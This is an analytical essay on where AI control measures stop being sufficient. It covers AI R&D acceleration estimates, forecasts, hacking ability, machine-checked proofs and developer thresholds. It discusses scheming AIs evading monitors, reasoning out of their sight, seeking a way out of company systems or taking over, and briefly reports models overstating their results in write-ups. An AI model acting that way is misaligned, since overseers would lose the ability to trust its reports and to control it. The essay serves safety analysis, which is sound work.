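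Unreliable control can lower the risk, let a company run an AI for longer, or do some of both. For example, suppose a company runs a superhuman AI that carries a 20% chance of catastrophe each month, and control halves that chance. Over three months, control raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 51% to 73%. If the company then runs the AI for six months instead, the chance falls to 53%. It has taken about the same risk as three months without control, but gets twice as much work from the AI. The extra work may justify that risk if it helps make the next AIs safe, but not if it goes into new products.

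Control may also change what a scheming AI decides to do. Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, distinguishes between restricting an AI's options for going rogue and making good behaviour more attractive to it. Together, these could deter an AI from attempting a takeover even if control would fail to stop the attempt half the time. For example, an AI might value being well treated 60% as much as taking over, and get nothing if its attempt failed. It would try to take over if its chance of success were 90%, but not if control had reduced that chance to 50%.

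This only works if the AI itself thinks its chances are poor. Carlsmith sees the central challenge in restricting an AI's options as the possibility that advanced AIs might use strategies humans couldn't come up with. The company could believe it had reduced the AI's chance of success to 50% when the AI knew of a plan that was almost certain to work.

Others expect a sharper break. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, told Reed that he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, success in controlling human-level AIs would be a poor guide to how well control will work on more capable ones. Aguirre, on the podcast Clearer Thinking, compared people controlling a true superintelligence to "a fern controlling General Motors", which implies that slightly more vigilance would not help.

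The value of unreliable control also depends on what an AI still has to do after it gets past the safeguards. If it needs chips, factories and human helpers, people may have time to notice and respond, but if it can quickly invent technology that makes most of these unnecessary, they may be unable to recover from the first serious failure. Greenblatt thinks the AIs at 6 SDs would have about a 50% chance of achieving, within a year, technological progress as transformative as extreme forms of atomically precise manufacturing (building things atom by atom). A company that discovered a breach within a week of it happening might therefore still be able to stop the AIs, if it could shut down its computers without their help.

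## How close are present systems to the estimated limits?

In late 2026, AI probably makes Anthropic's researchers 2.5 to 12 times as fast. Proponents of AI control expected it to work on AIs of about this kind, so present systems still seem to be below the limit when measured by research speed. They are harder to place relative to human experts. AIs have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, but they still fail at about half of the research tasks from OpenAI's staff that would take a person two to four hours.

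### How much faster is AI progress?

The best measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. Its staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing.

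This figure measures how fast the models are improving from all causes, so it doesn't mean that AI has made the staff twice as fast.

METR based its public estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. Other analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1x to 2.9x. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4x. One possible reason for the lower figure is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was.

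Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said publishing it could speed up other AI developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the remaining evidence is mostly about tasks with clear answers. That evidence is therefore of little use for judging how fast safety research is going.

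METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that researchers also need compute for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly got much faster would have a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic did this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

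Tadepalli argues from Anthropic's incentives, whereas METR saw internal figures. But METR calls its 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

### From faster progress to faster labour

Most estimates of where control fails are in terms of labour. Doubling overall progress requires labour to speed up by more than 2x, and how much more depends on the assumptions. The first three rows of this table use the conversion Greenblatt published in April 2026.

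| Assumption | Labour acceleration |
|---|---|
| Progress doubled, and compute for experiments grew in step with labour | 2.5x |
| AI made progress 1.7x as fast, with no extra compute for experiments | 3.7x |
| AI made progress 2x as fast, with no extra compute for experiments | 5.3x |
| AI made progress 2x as fast, and new ideas have become harder to find | about 10x |
| Anthropic staff's own informal reports | about 12x |

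The 1.7x in the second row is the AI Futures Project's estimate of how much of METR's doubling is due to AI. The fourth row comes from Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. By a calculation similar to Greenblatt's, Cotra finds that doubling the pace of progress would at first require labour to be 4 to 9 times as fast. But faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months it takes more labour to keep up the same pace. Cotra therefore guesses about 10x for the present, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions.

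Cotra notes that 10x is surprisingly close to the staff's figure of 12x. This agreement supports the 10x figure less than it appears to, because METR's earlier research found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions.

All these figures are well above what Greenblatt expected. In April, his best guess for labour acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55x. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he expected overall progress this year to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast. Either AI became much more useful over the summer or the April estimate was too low.

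OpenAI has published other numbers that are easy to mistake for a research speedup. In September its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of AI work for every day a human worked. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) explains that this measures only how long the agents run, so a day spent on a failed experiment counts as much as a day that produces a discovery. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds rapid growth in what the researchers' use of agents would cost at public prices, which is also a measure of input. If use doubles every month for a year, it rises about 4,000-fold, and nobody thinks research will speed up by that much.

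How close present systems seem to the limit depends greatly on whether the speedup is measured for labour or for AI R&D as a whole. In 2024, Shlegeris described AIs that speed up AI R&D tenfold as "not that scary", and used the figure for both. Anthropic may already have an AI that speeds up labour tenfold, but its overall progress is only twice as fast as before. Greenblatt and Shlegeris's original 30x figure was for R&D as a whole, and present AIs are far below it.

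Larsen's 80% interval for Min-H, the general capability at which AIs could take over safety research, starts at 5x. Taken at face value, Cotra's 10x figure means there is some chance that Anthropic has already reached Min-H. This is hard to believe given what AIs can and can't do in research.

### What agents can do without help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Researchers choose which tasks to assign, so these figures don't measure the share of all research that AI can do.

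Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours, so their 50% time horizon on this work is probably a few hours. Greenblatt's ladder pairs a four-hour horizon with a 3x AI, so OpenAI's results suggest that these agents are at the lower end of the table above.

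AIs do worse at coming up with ideas. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described a test that gave two models thousands of dollars for experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, although they already knew about the method. These percentages compare one invention with another and can't be converted into a speedup.

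In July, Kirgis and colleagues reported a similar pattern in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on them rejected both results.

AI can speed up research a lot even if its ideas are poor. If a researcher spends 80% of the time on engineering and 20% on deciding what to try, an AI that does all the engineering almost instantly would make the researcher five times as fast, even if it never has a good idea. A 30x speedup would leave the researcher only about 3% of the original time for work the AI can't do, so the AI would also have to do most of the deciding what to try.

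Measuring AIs by how much they speed up research probably makes present systems look closer to the limit than they are. AIs that work like very fast engineers can produce a 5x or even a 10x speedup, but the estimates of the limit are about AIs that can plan, judge and persuade as well as the best people. Further speedups may be more worrying than earlier ones, because AIs will probably need those abilities to achieve them.

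In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment and colleagues at METR also warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. As an AI approaches the limit, its developer may therefore know less about how close it is.

### When might AI reach the limit?

METR's assessment led several forecasters to expect much faster progress. In the AI Futures Project's new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

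The second milestone matters more for control because it is close to TEDAI, and Greenblatt expected control to be breaking down at capabilities slightly above TEDAI. If the forecast and his estimate are both right, control could be near its limit in little more than a year.

The forecast doesn't depend entirely on AI research speeding up further. Lifland and colleagues find that if progress continues at its recent pace, the superhuman AI researcher would arrive by the end of 2027. Their other simple methods give dates between late 2027 and mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate, the median arrival date is February 2027.

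Greenblatt's 2025 figures allow a rough check. He thought AIs gained about 1.4 standard deviations of ability a year at the ordinary pace, so they would gain about 2.8 a year at twice that pace. The best of 1,000 researchers is a little over 3 standard deviations above the median. If AIs now have about the judgement of a median researcher, as the AI Futures Project's model typically implies, they would match the best of 1,000 in just over a year at the doubled pace.

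This calculation uses a guess for each step, and Epoch's test suggests that the first guess may be too generous. The forecasters' record is also a reason for caution. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress by 1.7x or more by November. A model that underestimated the speedup so badly could also overestimate it.

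Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. On that view, control might remain sufficient for well over a decade, though even a 20% chance of having only two years would be reason enough to prepare now.

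Much of the disagreement is about what happens after the engineering is automated. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a doubling of progress from extra labour rules out the strongest claims that compute limits research. But a shortage of compute could still slow progress later, and some new algorithms may only work in larger training runs. Davidson therefore became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow.

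In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at engineering large computer systems within a few years. Lambert thinks this will make experiments far easier but won't make the models very different in nature. Such AIs might never reach the limit in persuasion or strategy, but they could reach it in hacking, which has a lot in common with engineering.

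### Has hacking run ahead?

Greenblatt and Shlegeris's 2024 case depended on dangerous skills improving at roughly the same rate as general ability. Hacking is the best test of this so far. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability it considered a large advance, to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, which put the model about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence was less clear on whether Mythos was much better at finding flaws in practice.

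Mythos being ahead of the trend in hacking doesn't by itself contradict the 2024 argument, since it may have been ahead in everything. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could also see a jump in general ability at Mythos. If both jumped by about the same amount, hacking ability rose in line with general ability, and a model this capable overall came earlier than the trend predicted.

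Epoch's result counts more clearly against a smaller part of the argument, Greenblatt and Shlegeris's expectation that an AI's performance on different tasks within one dangerous domain would mostly rise and fall together. Finding flaws and exploiting them are both hacking, but Mythos seems to have improved much more at exploiting them. A developer that had tested only for finding flaws could have missed most of the change.

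Seven months is also long compared with the time developers need to prepare. If a company needs three months to set up new safety measures and schedules them according to the trend, an AI that arrives seven months early will be in use before work on the measures begins.

None of this makes Mythos wildly superhuman in the 2024 sense. Security experts can generally study an attack and understand how it works, even if they wouldn't have found it. So far the evidence fits the view that dangerous skills rise roughly with general ability, with gaps of months between them. It doesn't show what would happen if AI passed the best human hackers, where there is no human trend to compare it with.

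Present models perform like experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind call this unevenness "jaggedness" and want developers to measure each model's strengths and weaknesses. A model's weaknesses determine how useful it is, but for control its greatest strengths matter more than its average ability, because it needs only one way past the safety measures.

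### Proofs beyond human reach

Mathematics is now the clearest case of AI doing what people couldn't. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. Alpöge guided the approach but told Mowshowitz's readers that by the end Claude had contributed far more than any human.

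The proof was 17 million lines long, written in a language called Lean. A person reading one line every five seconds, 40 hours a week, would need about 11 years to finish it, but the community behind Lean certified it as correct the next day.

This was possible because people didn't have to follow the proof. Lean is a language in which a computer checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People have to trust the checking program, which is small compared with the proofs it can check, and read the statement at the end to make sure it is the Riemann hypothesis. They don't have to trust Claude, because if a scheming AI put a false step anywhere in the 17 million lines, the proof would fail the check.

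People can also come to understand a proof later. According to the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, whose computer checks confirmed the result, a 76,000-line version was online by November 25. Reading it at the same speed would take less than three weeks, though reading a proof falls far short of understanding it.

The Riemann proof is plausibly wildly superhuman in Greenblatt and Shlegeris's sense, since no human team had found one. But it creates none of the danger they had in mind, because a simple program can check whether the proof is correct. Wildly superhuman ability therefore threatens control only where nothing simpler than the AI can check the result.

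Even in mathematics, where software can check the result, the developer still needs to control what agents do while they work. In September, Live Science reported, about 10,000 OpenAI agents spent 88 hours solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. (OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster dispute the credit for the method.) The agents' combined running time was about 100 years. Lean can confirm their proof, but it can't detect whether an agent spent some of that time looking for a way out of OpenAI's systems.

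### Where nothing plays the part of Lean

Most of the domains that worried Greenblatt and Shlegeris lack a check this good. The next table compares what people can test in each domain with what they would need to know.

| Domain | What people can test | What they can't easily test |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | whether a particular attack works | whether a system has no flaws left |
| Persuasion | whether people change their minds | whether they changed them for good reasons |
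| Experimental science | whether a result holds up when someone repeats the experiment | whether a product has harmful effects years later |
| Alignment research | whether a method works on present models | whether it will work on a much more capable one |
| Strategy | whether a forecast about next month comes true | whether a different plan would have gone better |

In hacking, attackers can check their success more easily than defenders can. An AI can practise an attack until it works, but a defender who repairs 100 flaws doesn't know whether another remains. Computer-checked proofs could also help here, by showing that a piece of software meets a precise description of what it should do. But programmers would have to write the description correctly and do this for all the software that matters, which almost nobody has done.

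Persuasion may be the worst case. A developer could easily measure whether an AI changes people's minds and train it on the results, so the skill can improve quickly. But that measurement can't distinguish an AI that convinces people of true things from one that convinces them of anything. People also can't use their own judgement to check this, because the AI is influencing that judgement.

In alignment research and strategy, the important answers come too late. This is the problem Wentworth raised about flawed research that looks good, and the mathematical results don't reduce it.

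In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues from AI's rapid progress in fields with checkable answers that AI research is next. Patel thinks AIs as good as the best human AI researchers are at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. Much of the work of making models more capable can be checked quickly by seeing whether the new model scores higher. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that the tests on which agents do well cover only narrow tasks of this kind.

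If both are right, AI will speed up the checkable part of AI research first. Capabilities would then rise quickly while conceptual safety work lagged, which would push Min-H towards or past the level where control fails.

### Where developers have drawn lines

AI companies have set several capability thresholds, and Anthropic's is the closest to the speedup scale. In Cotra's summary, the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI R&D. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more compute.

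In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite confidential version of the company's report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

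On November 10, Anthropic said in its amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Because the threshold covers expected as well as observed progress, Anthropic could meet it without settling whether the present figure is 1.9 or 2.1, which would probably be hard to do with estimates running from 1.1x to 2.9x.

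The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out two exploratory levels of "instrumental reasoning", the skills an AI would need to get around its overseers. At the first level, a model understands its situation well enough and is stealthy enough that, without additional safeguards, Google couldn't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The main safeguard Google proposes is an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. At the second level, the model can reason effectively in ways such a monitor can't follow, and the framework leaves further safeguards to future research.

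The second level comes closer than any other company threshold to marking a limit of control, but it covers only monitoring. If monitoring failed, a developer could still restrict what the model can access, have people review its work and limit how many copies run. OpenAI's trouble monitoring Astra suggests that models may approach such a level before they match top human experts overall.

The 2025 safety paper by Shah and colleagues, also from Google DeepMind, uses its 99th-percentile line only to mark which AIs its plan covers. The plan's measures might fail below that line or keep working above it.

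In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. On November 30, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and a company that wanted to exceed one would first have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

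Such an agreement needs a measure, and the suggested one, from Pachocki, is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text:

```
perplexity  =  exp(average of −ln p)
```

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

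A company can measure a model's perplexity precisely and with little compute before turning the model into a product. But perplexity is an odd measure of how far AI exceeds people. In *Language Models are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models of the time. By this measure, AI passed human level years ago, when it couldn't have threatened anyone's control measures. Companies would have to work out separately which perplexity corresponds to which dangerous skill.

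Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures for the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. This training can make a model much better at hacking or long tasks without making it better at predicting text. So two models with the same perplexity could be on opposite sides of the point where control stops being sufficient.

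### Why a threshold is not an estimate of the limit

Companies set these thresholds to decide when they must add safeguards or look more closely at the risks. A sensible threshold comes well before the danger, so that there is time to do both. When a model crosses one, the old safeguards may no longer be enough, but better ones might still work.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

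A threshold gives half as much warning when AI improves twice as fast. If the AI Futures Project is right, AIs near the limit of control could arrive little more than a year after Anthropic's November 2026 announcement. On Erdil's median forecast, the gap would be closer to 14 years, and Anthropic would have set its threshold very early.

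## Why do the estimates differ so much?

Estimates of where AI control stops being sufficient range from about human level to no limit. The table lists the main ones by date.

| Author | Year | Unit | Where control holds or fails | Work it has to allow | Conditions assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose and Pope | 2023 | none | holds indefinitely, because each generation helps with the next | helping to train the next AI | training gives AIs the intended values |
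| Greenblatt and Shlegeris | 2024 | speed of R&D; kind of skill | holds at about 30x; fails once an AI is wildly superhuman at a dangerous skill | most research and security work | a careful company with a reasonably capable trusted AI |
| Habryka | 2024 | comparison with people | may fail at about human level | long research tasks | the AI reasons at length without text and resists training |
| Greenblatt | October 2024 | comparison with people | probably breaking down slightly above any human | speeding up R&D | control is neither very easy nor very well done |
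| Shlegeris | October 2024 | comparison with experts; effective compute | helps a lot when AIs make top experts obsolete; hardly at all with a million times more effective compute | AI R&D | about as much trouble as good security against human attackers |
| Wentworth | 2025 | comparison with people | may hold at roughly human level, but most of the danger comes later | aligning a superintelligence | nobody can test the answer in time |
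| Greenblatt | 2025 | standard deviations (SDs) above the best human | might barely hold at 4; probably fails at 6 | a limited amount of AI work | a lot of human auditing; tight limits on speed and number |
| Aguirre | 2025 | comparison with people | very hard or intractable once AI passes human intelligence | anything, with people still truly in charge | companies compete and AI improves quickly |
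| Greenblatt and Larsen | 2026 | capability needed for handoff | probably holds until AIs could take over safety research (80% interval 5x to 100x) | safety research up to handoff | a responsible company 1 to 12 months ahead |

Some of these authors disagree less than the table suggests. To find out which, someone could describe a particular AI in a particular company and ask each of them for the chance of a catastrophe within a year. If two of them gave the same number, they would only be disagreeing about whether to call control sufficient at that level of risk.

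### Different words for similar claims

Greenblatt and Shlegeris's estimates from October 2024 and 2025 use three different units, but they overlap once converted. At Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) per tenfold gain in effective compute, a millionfold gain adds about 7 SDs, so Shlegeris's range runs from roughly the best human to 6 or 7 SDs above that. Greenblatt's "slightly smarter than any human" is near the bottom of this range, and his 4 SDs is around the middle. The 4 SD figure assumes tight limits on how fast the AIs run and how many there are, so the difference between his two estimates doesn't necessarily mean he became more optimistic.

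The 30x and 5x to 100x figures in the table aren't directly comparable either, because the first is for R&D as a whole and the second is probably for labour.

People also mean different things by "sufficient". Greenblatt and Shlegeris require control to prevent a catastrophe, while Aguirre requires it to leave people in charge, and control could do the first without the second. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), Aguirre's warning means that people could survive the arrival of more capable AI and still find that they had unwittingly given up their power.

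Even the word "misaligned" caused some confusion in *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?* When Greenblatt talked about detecting serious misalignment, Habryka said that all present AIs are seriously misaligned with him because they don't understand human values the way he does. Greenblatt meant AIs that deliberately act against people. The two cleared this up in a few lines, but readers comparing separate essays can't ask the writers what they meant.

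### Disagreements that remain

Guesses about how much safety research people need before they can move beyond control range from 2.5 to 125 human-years, partly because people want to use controlled AIs for different things. In the same dialogue, Greenblatt listed several possible goals. The most ambitious is to make AIs so trustworthy that people could safely give them full power over the world. A more modest one is to develop ways of controlling or aligning somewhat stronger AIs. A company could also work with governments and use its AIs' advantages to prevent anyone from building much stronger ones for a long time. That would require a lot of political success but much less alignment theory, so control might be sufficient for this goal but not for the most ambitious one.

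The workload also matters less if capabilities research speeds up along with safety research. A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that, without an agreement to pause, capabilities researchers would be using the same AIs, so using them for safety research would only stop the gap from growing even faster. On this view, speeding up both by 10x wouldn't help safety research finish first.

People also disagree about how uneven AI abilities will be. In the discussion of *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, Greenblatt described a top-human-expert-dominating AI (TEDAI) as feeling roughly as smart as a top expert. A commenter instead imagined that it would feel much smarter than a top expert in more than half of all fields but have surprising weaknesses in a few others. If the commenter is right, an AI could become too good at hacking or persuasion for control to be sufficient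 well before it met the definition of TEDAI, and the estimate that control lasts until about TEDAI would be too optimistic. The commenter also thought it would be easier to train an AI to seem smart than to do a good job across many fields. People who judge capability by impression could then overestimate an AI's research ability and still underestimate its hacking ability.

Estimates also differ because people disagree about how well humans can check research. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth describes a researcher who invents a clever test of whether an AI is solving hard problems or only producing work that looks good. The test doesn't measure what the researcher thinks it does, and Wentworth considers this the normal result when nobody understands the field deeply. More optimistic people expect researchers to find and fix such mistakes as they go. That seems likely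 for experiments on present models, where a bad test will often give strange results, but much less likely for a theory about AIs that don't exist yet.

Expectations about the pace of progress have changed quickly. Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research in spring 2026 that he had expected AI to progress a bit more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected it to go "a decent amount faster", partly because more useful AIs also speed up AI research. A sceptic in another discussion argued that research still has to wait while senior researchers decide which large experiments to run, and that AIs without good research judgement can't make those decisions. If so, much of the work would continue at its old pace even after a tenfold gain in engineering, and developers would have longer to prepare for each new AI. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled supports the expectation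 of faster progress, but the sceptic had also allowed for a significant speedup.

### How much risk is acceptable?

Some people put the limit lower because they accept less risk. In their 2024 argument for AI control, written for Redwood Research, Greenblatt and Shlegeris warned that when the measured risk from a scheming AI is below 1%, the actual risk is probably more like 5% to 20%.

Mistakes in the evaluation make a strict standard very hard to meet. Suppose a scheming AI poses an actual risk of 10%, with 1 percentage point coming from plans the test team found and 9 from mistakes in the evaluation. If the company blocks nine-tenths of the plans it knows about, the measured risk falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the actual risk only falls from 10% to 9.1%. Someone who insists on less than 1% would have to reject control here however good the test results were, unless they also had a reason to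 think the AI probably wasn't scheming.

Shlegeris put the chance of scheming at 20% for an AI that speeds up AI R&D tenfold. This brings the overall risk down to between 1% and 4%. Anywhere in that range, someone who accepts a 5% risk would call control sufficient, while someone who accepts only 0.5% would not.

The period the risk covers also matters. If a company accepts a 2% risk for each new AI and builds five, the total risk is about 10%, assuming the risks are independent. The company's safety team might call each decision cautious, while the public would mostly care about the total.

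What people consider a low risk can also change. One safety researcher presented a plan that would leave a 10–20% chance of AI takeover and later called it objectively unacceptable. The researcher had once thought the danger was much higher, so 10–20% had come to feel "pretty chill and low".

The usual argument for accepting such risks is that stopping is risky too. Suppose a company can continue with a 7% risk of catastrophe or stop and let a reckless rival take the lead. If the rival has a 50% chance of building a dangerous AI, and that AI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, then stopping carries a 20% risk and continuing looks better. If the rival has only a 10% chance of building such an AI, stopping carries a 4% risk and is the safer choice. Greenblatt and Shlegeris accept this kind of reasoning in extreme cases. They say a company facing a massive risk from inaction might have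 to deploy a model it knows to be misaligned and rely on control alone.

This reasoning is easy to abuse, because the company estimates the danger from its rival and also gains from continuing.

### How careful is the developer?

Most of the optimistic estimates are about a careful company. Greenblatt and Shlegeris guessed that control would take 10% of a company's resources once AI had doubled the company's speed. If progress falls in proportion, the company loses a little over a month of progress each year to a rival that uses no resources on control. A company with a 12-month lead would still be well ahead after a year, but one with a one-month lead would have fallen behind, so it might skip some of the measures even if its managers believed in them.

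Redwood Research's 2024 piece compares controlling AI to protecting Coinbase, which holds huge amounts of cryptocurrency that many people would like to steal. Coinbase's security teams constantly look for weaknesses, assuming that attackers will exploit them. Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought controlling AI was probably harder overall, even though an AI may get no second chance after a failed attempt, while Coinbase's attackers can try again. They expected control to work only at companies that made it a core priority.

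There is some reason to doubt that companies will do this well. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal AI agents.

Greenblatt has guessed that a company that tried very hard to evaluate and ensure control could reduce the danger by a factor of three to five, compared with one that didn't. A 20% risk, for example, would fall to between 4% and 7%. This suggests that two forecasters could differ several-fold about the risk from the same AI just because they imagined companies that put different amounts of effort into control.

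In one online exchange, a participant guessed that doing a very good job on huge amounts of fairly ordinary safety research could lower the risk of takeover from 50% to 5%. Another replied that a 90% reduction couldn't be right, because many of the ideas would work or fail together. For example, three measures that each halve the risk would reduce it to an eighth if they were independent. But if all three depended on the AI being unable to reason unseen, they might not reduce the risk at all from an AI that could.

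The estimates also depend on how a company would respond after catching an AI scheming. Habryka said most of his disagreement with Greenblatt was probably about this. He thought a company might find clear cases of scheming but didn't see how that would make the AI more useful. He also expected that the evidence wouldn't be airtight and that commercial pressure would keep pushing companies forward. Greenblatt thought it would be "a bit obviously insane" to continue with AIs that were obviously scheming, though he accepted that people might have to.

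### Plans A to E

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives numerical estimates of how much people's willingness to act could matter. Greenblatt describes five situations, in order of decreasing willingness.

- **Plan A:** strong international cooperation allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety while AI develops slowly and under control.
- **Plan B:** the US government secures one to three years of lead time for safety work.
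- **Plan C:** the leading AI company uses its own lead of two to nine months for work on misalignment, then hands off to AIs quickly and perhaps not very neatly.
- **Plan D:** a small team inside the company tries to reduce the risk with limited computing power and little support.
- **Plan E:** hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort, so the priority is to increase political will.

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The plans differ in what people do about AI and how long they have to do it. These figures cover any AI takeover, including after a handoff, so they aren't the chance that control measures fail. As a rough guide, a determined effort on control might cut the 75% risk by a factor of three to five, to 15–25%. That is still at least twice the risk under Plan A, which also includes ten years of other safety work.

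The same person can sound hopeful in one place and gloomy in another partly because the estimates assume different plans. In their roadmap, which assumes Plan C, Greenblatt and Larsen expect control to last until handoff. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario follows Plan A, with American and Chinese action delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Greenblatt thinks people should direct most of their efforts at Plans C and D, where company staff and leaders matter most. Under Plan D, though, a company is unlikely to carry out all the measures that the optimistic estimates assume.

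### One AI, different verdicts

A made-up example shows how much these assumptions matter. Take a 10x AI, about as smart as the median engineer at a top AI company, and start with these conditions:

- There is a 20% chance that the AI is scheming, which is Shlegeris's guess.
- A schemer would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe despite the control measures. This is within Greenblatt and Shlegeris's range of 5% to 20%.
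- The company accepts an overall risk of 5%.
- It needs safety research that would take people 2.5 years, and it has a 12-month lead.
- The AI makes safety research about 4 times as fast, following the roadmap's formula (10^0.6), and people need almost no time to check the results.

Control counts as sufficient here if the risk is no higher than the company accepts and the research is finished before the lead runs out.

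```
risk  =  20% × 10%       =  2%
time  =  2.5 years / 4   =  7.5 months
```

Both are within the limits, so control is sufficient. The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others fixed.

| Change | Result | Verdict | Where the verdict flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of scheming rises from 20% to 35% | 3.5% risk | sufficient | above 50% |
| Control slows the research by 10% | 8.3 months | sufficient | above 37.5% |
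| Company accepts 1% risk instead of 5% | 2% risk | insufficient | below 2% |
| Company makes little effort, so a schemer succeeds three to five times as often | 6–10% risk | insufficient | above 2.5 times as often |
| AI is unexpectedly good at hacking, so a schemer succeeds 40% of the time | 8% risk | insufficient | above 25% |
| Research would take people 25 years instead of 2.5 | 6 years 3 months | insufficient | above 4 years |
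| People need half as long to check research as to do it themselves | 22.5 months | insufficient | above 15% as long |
| Rival progresses faster, cutting the lead to 6 months | 7.5 months | insufficient | below 7.5 months |

The AI speeds up R&D labour by 10x in every row. Six of the eight changes make control insufficient, and all six are within the range of what people in this debate seriously expect or demand. The threshold is especially low for the time people need to check research. If checking a result takes them 10% as long as producing it, the work takes 10.5 months and the company finishes in time. At 20%, the work takes 13.5 months, which is too long.

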